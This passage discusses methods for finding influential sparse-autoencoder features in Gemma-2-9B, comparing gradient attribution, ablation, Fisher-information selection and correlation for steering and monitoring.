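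Gemma-2-9B's SAE has 131,072 features, so testing each one on 1,755 prompts would take 230 million runs. One backward pass per prompt gives a first-order estimate of every feature's effect, whereas a physical robot provides no gradient to use this way. Researchers can also rerun a language model from exactly the same state, as experimenters did with the Atari emulator, so they need statistics only to generalise from one prompt to others.

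However, random torques stay within the robot's allowed range, while an edit can create combinations of activations that no text would produce. The model's response to such an unnatural state may be poor evidence of what a feature does when the model runs normally. This is not a problem for someone who intends to steer the model with the same edit.

A feature can have a large effect without improving the model's answers. The features that Guo and colleagues selected by attribution strongly changed the probability of the right answer, but the comparison counted increases and decreases alike. Cho and colleagues tested a method that selects features by Fisher information, a measure of sensitivity based on squared gradients. It reached 52.8% on MMLU, compared with 55.5% for selection by correlation. One possible reason is that squaring removes the gradient's sign. A researcher who wants better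 answers could use signed gradients to make the shortlist, then steer those features at the intended strength and check whether the answers improve.

Activation is the right criterion for some purposes. A monitor that flags toxic text needs a feature that is active on such text, whether or not ablating that feature would change what the model writes.
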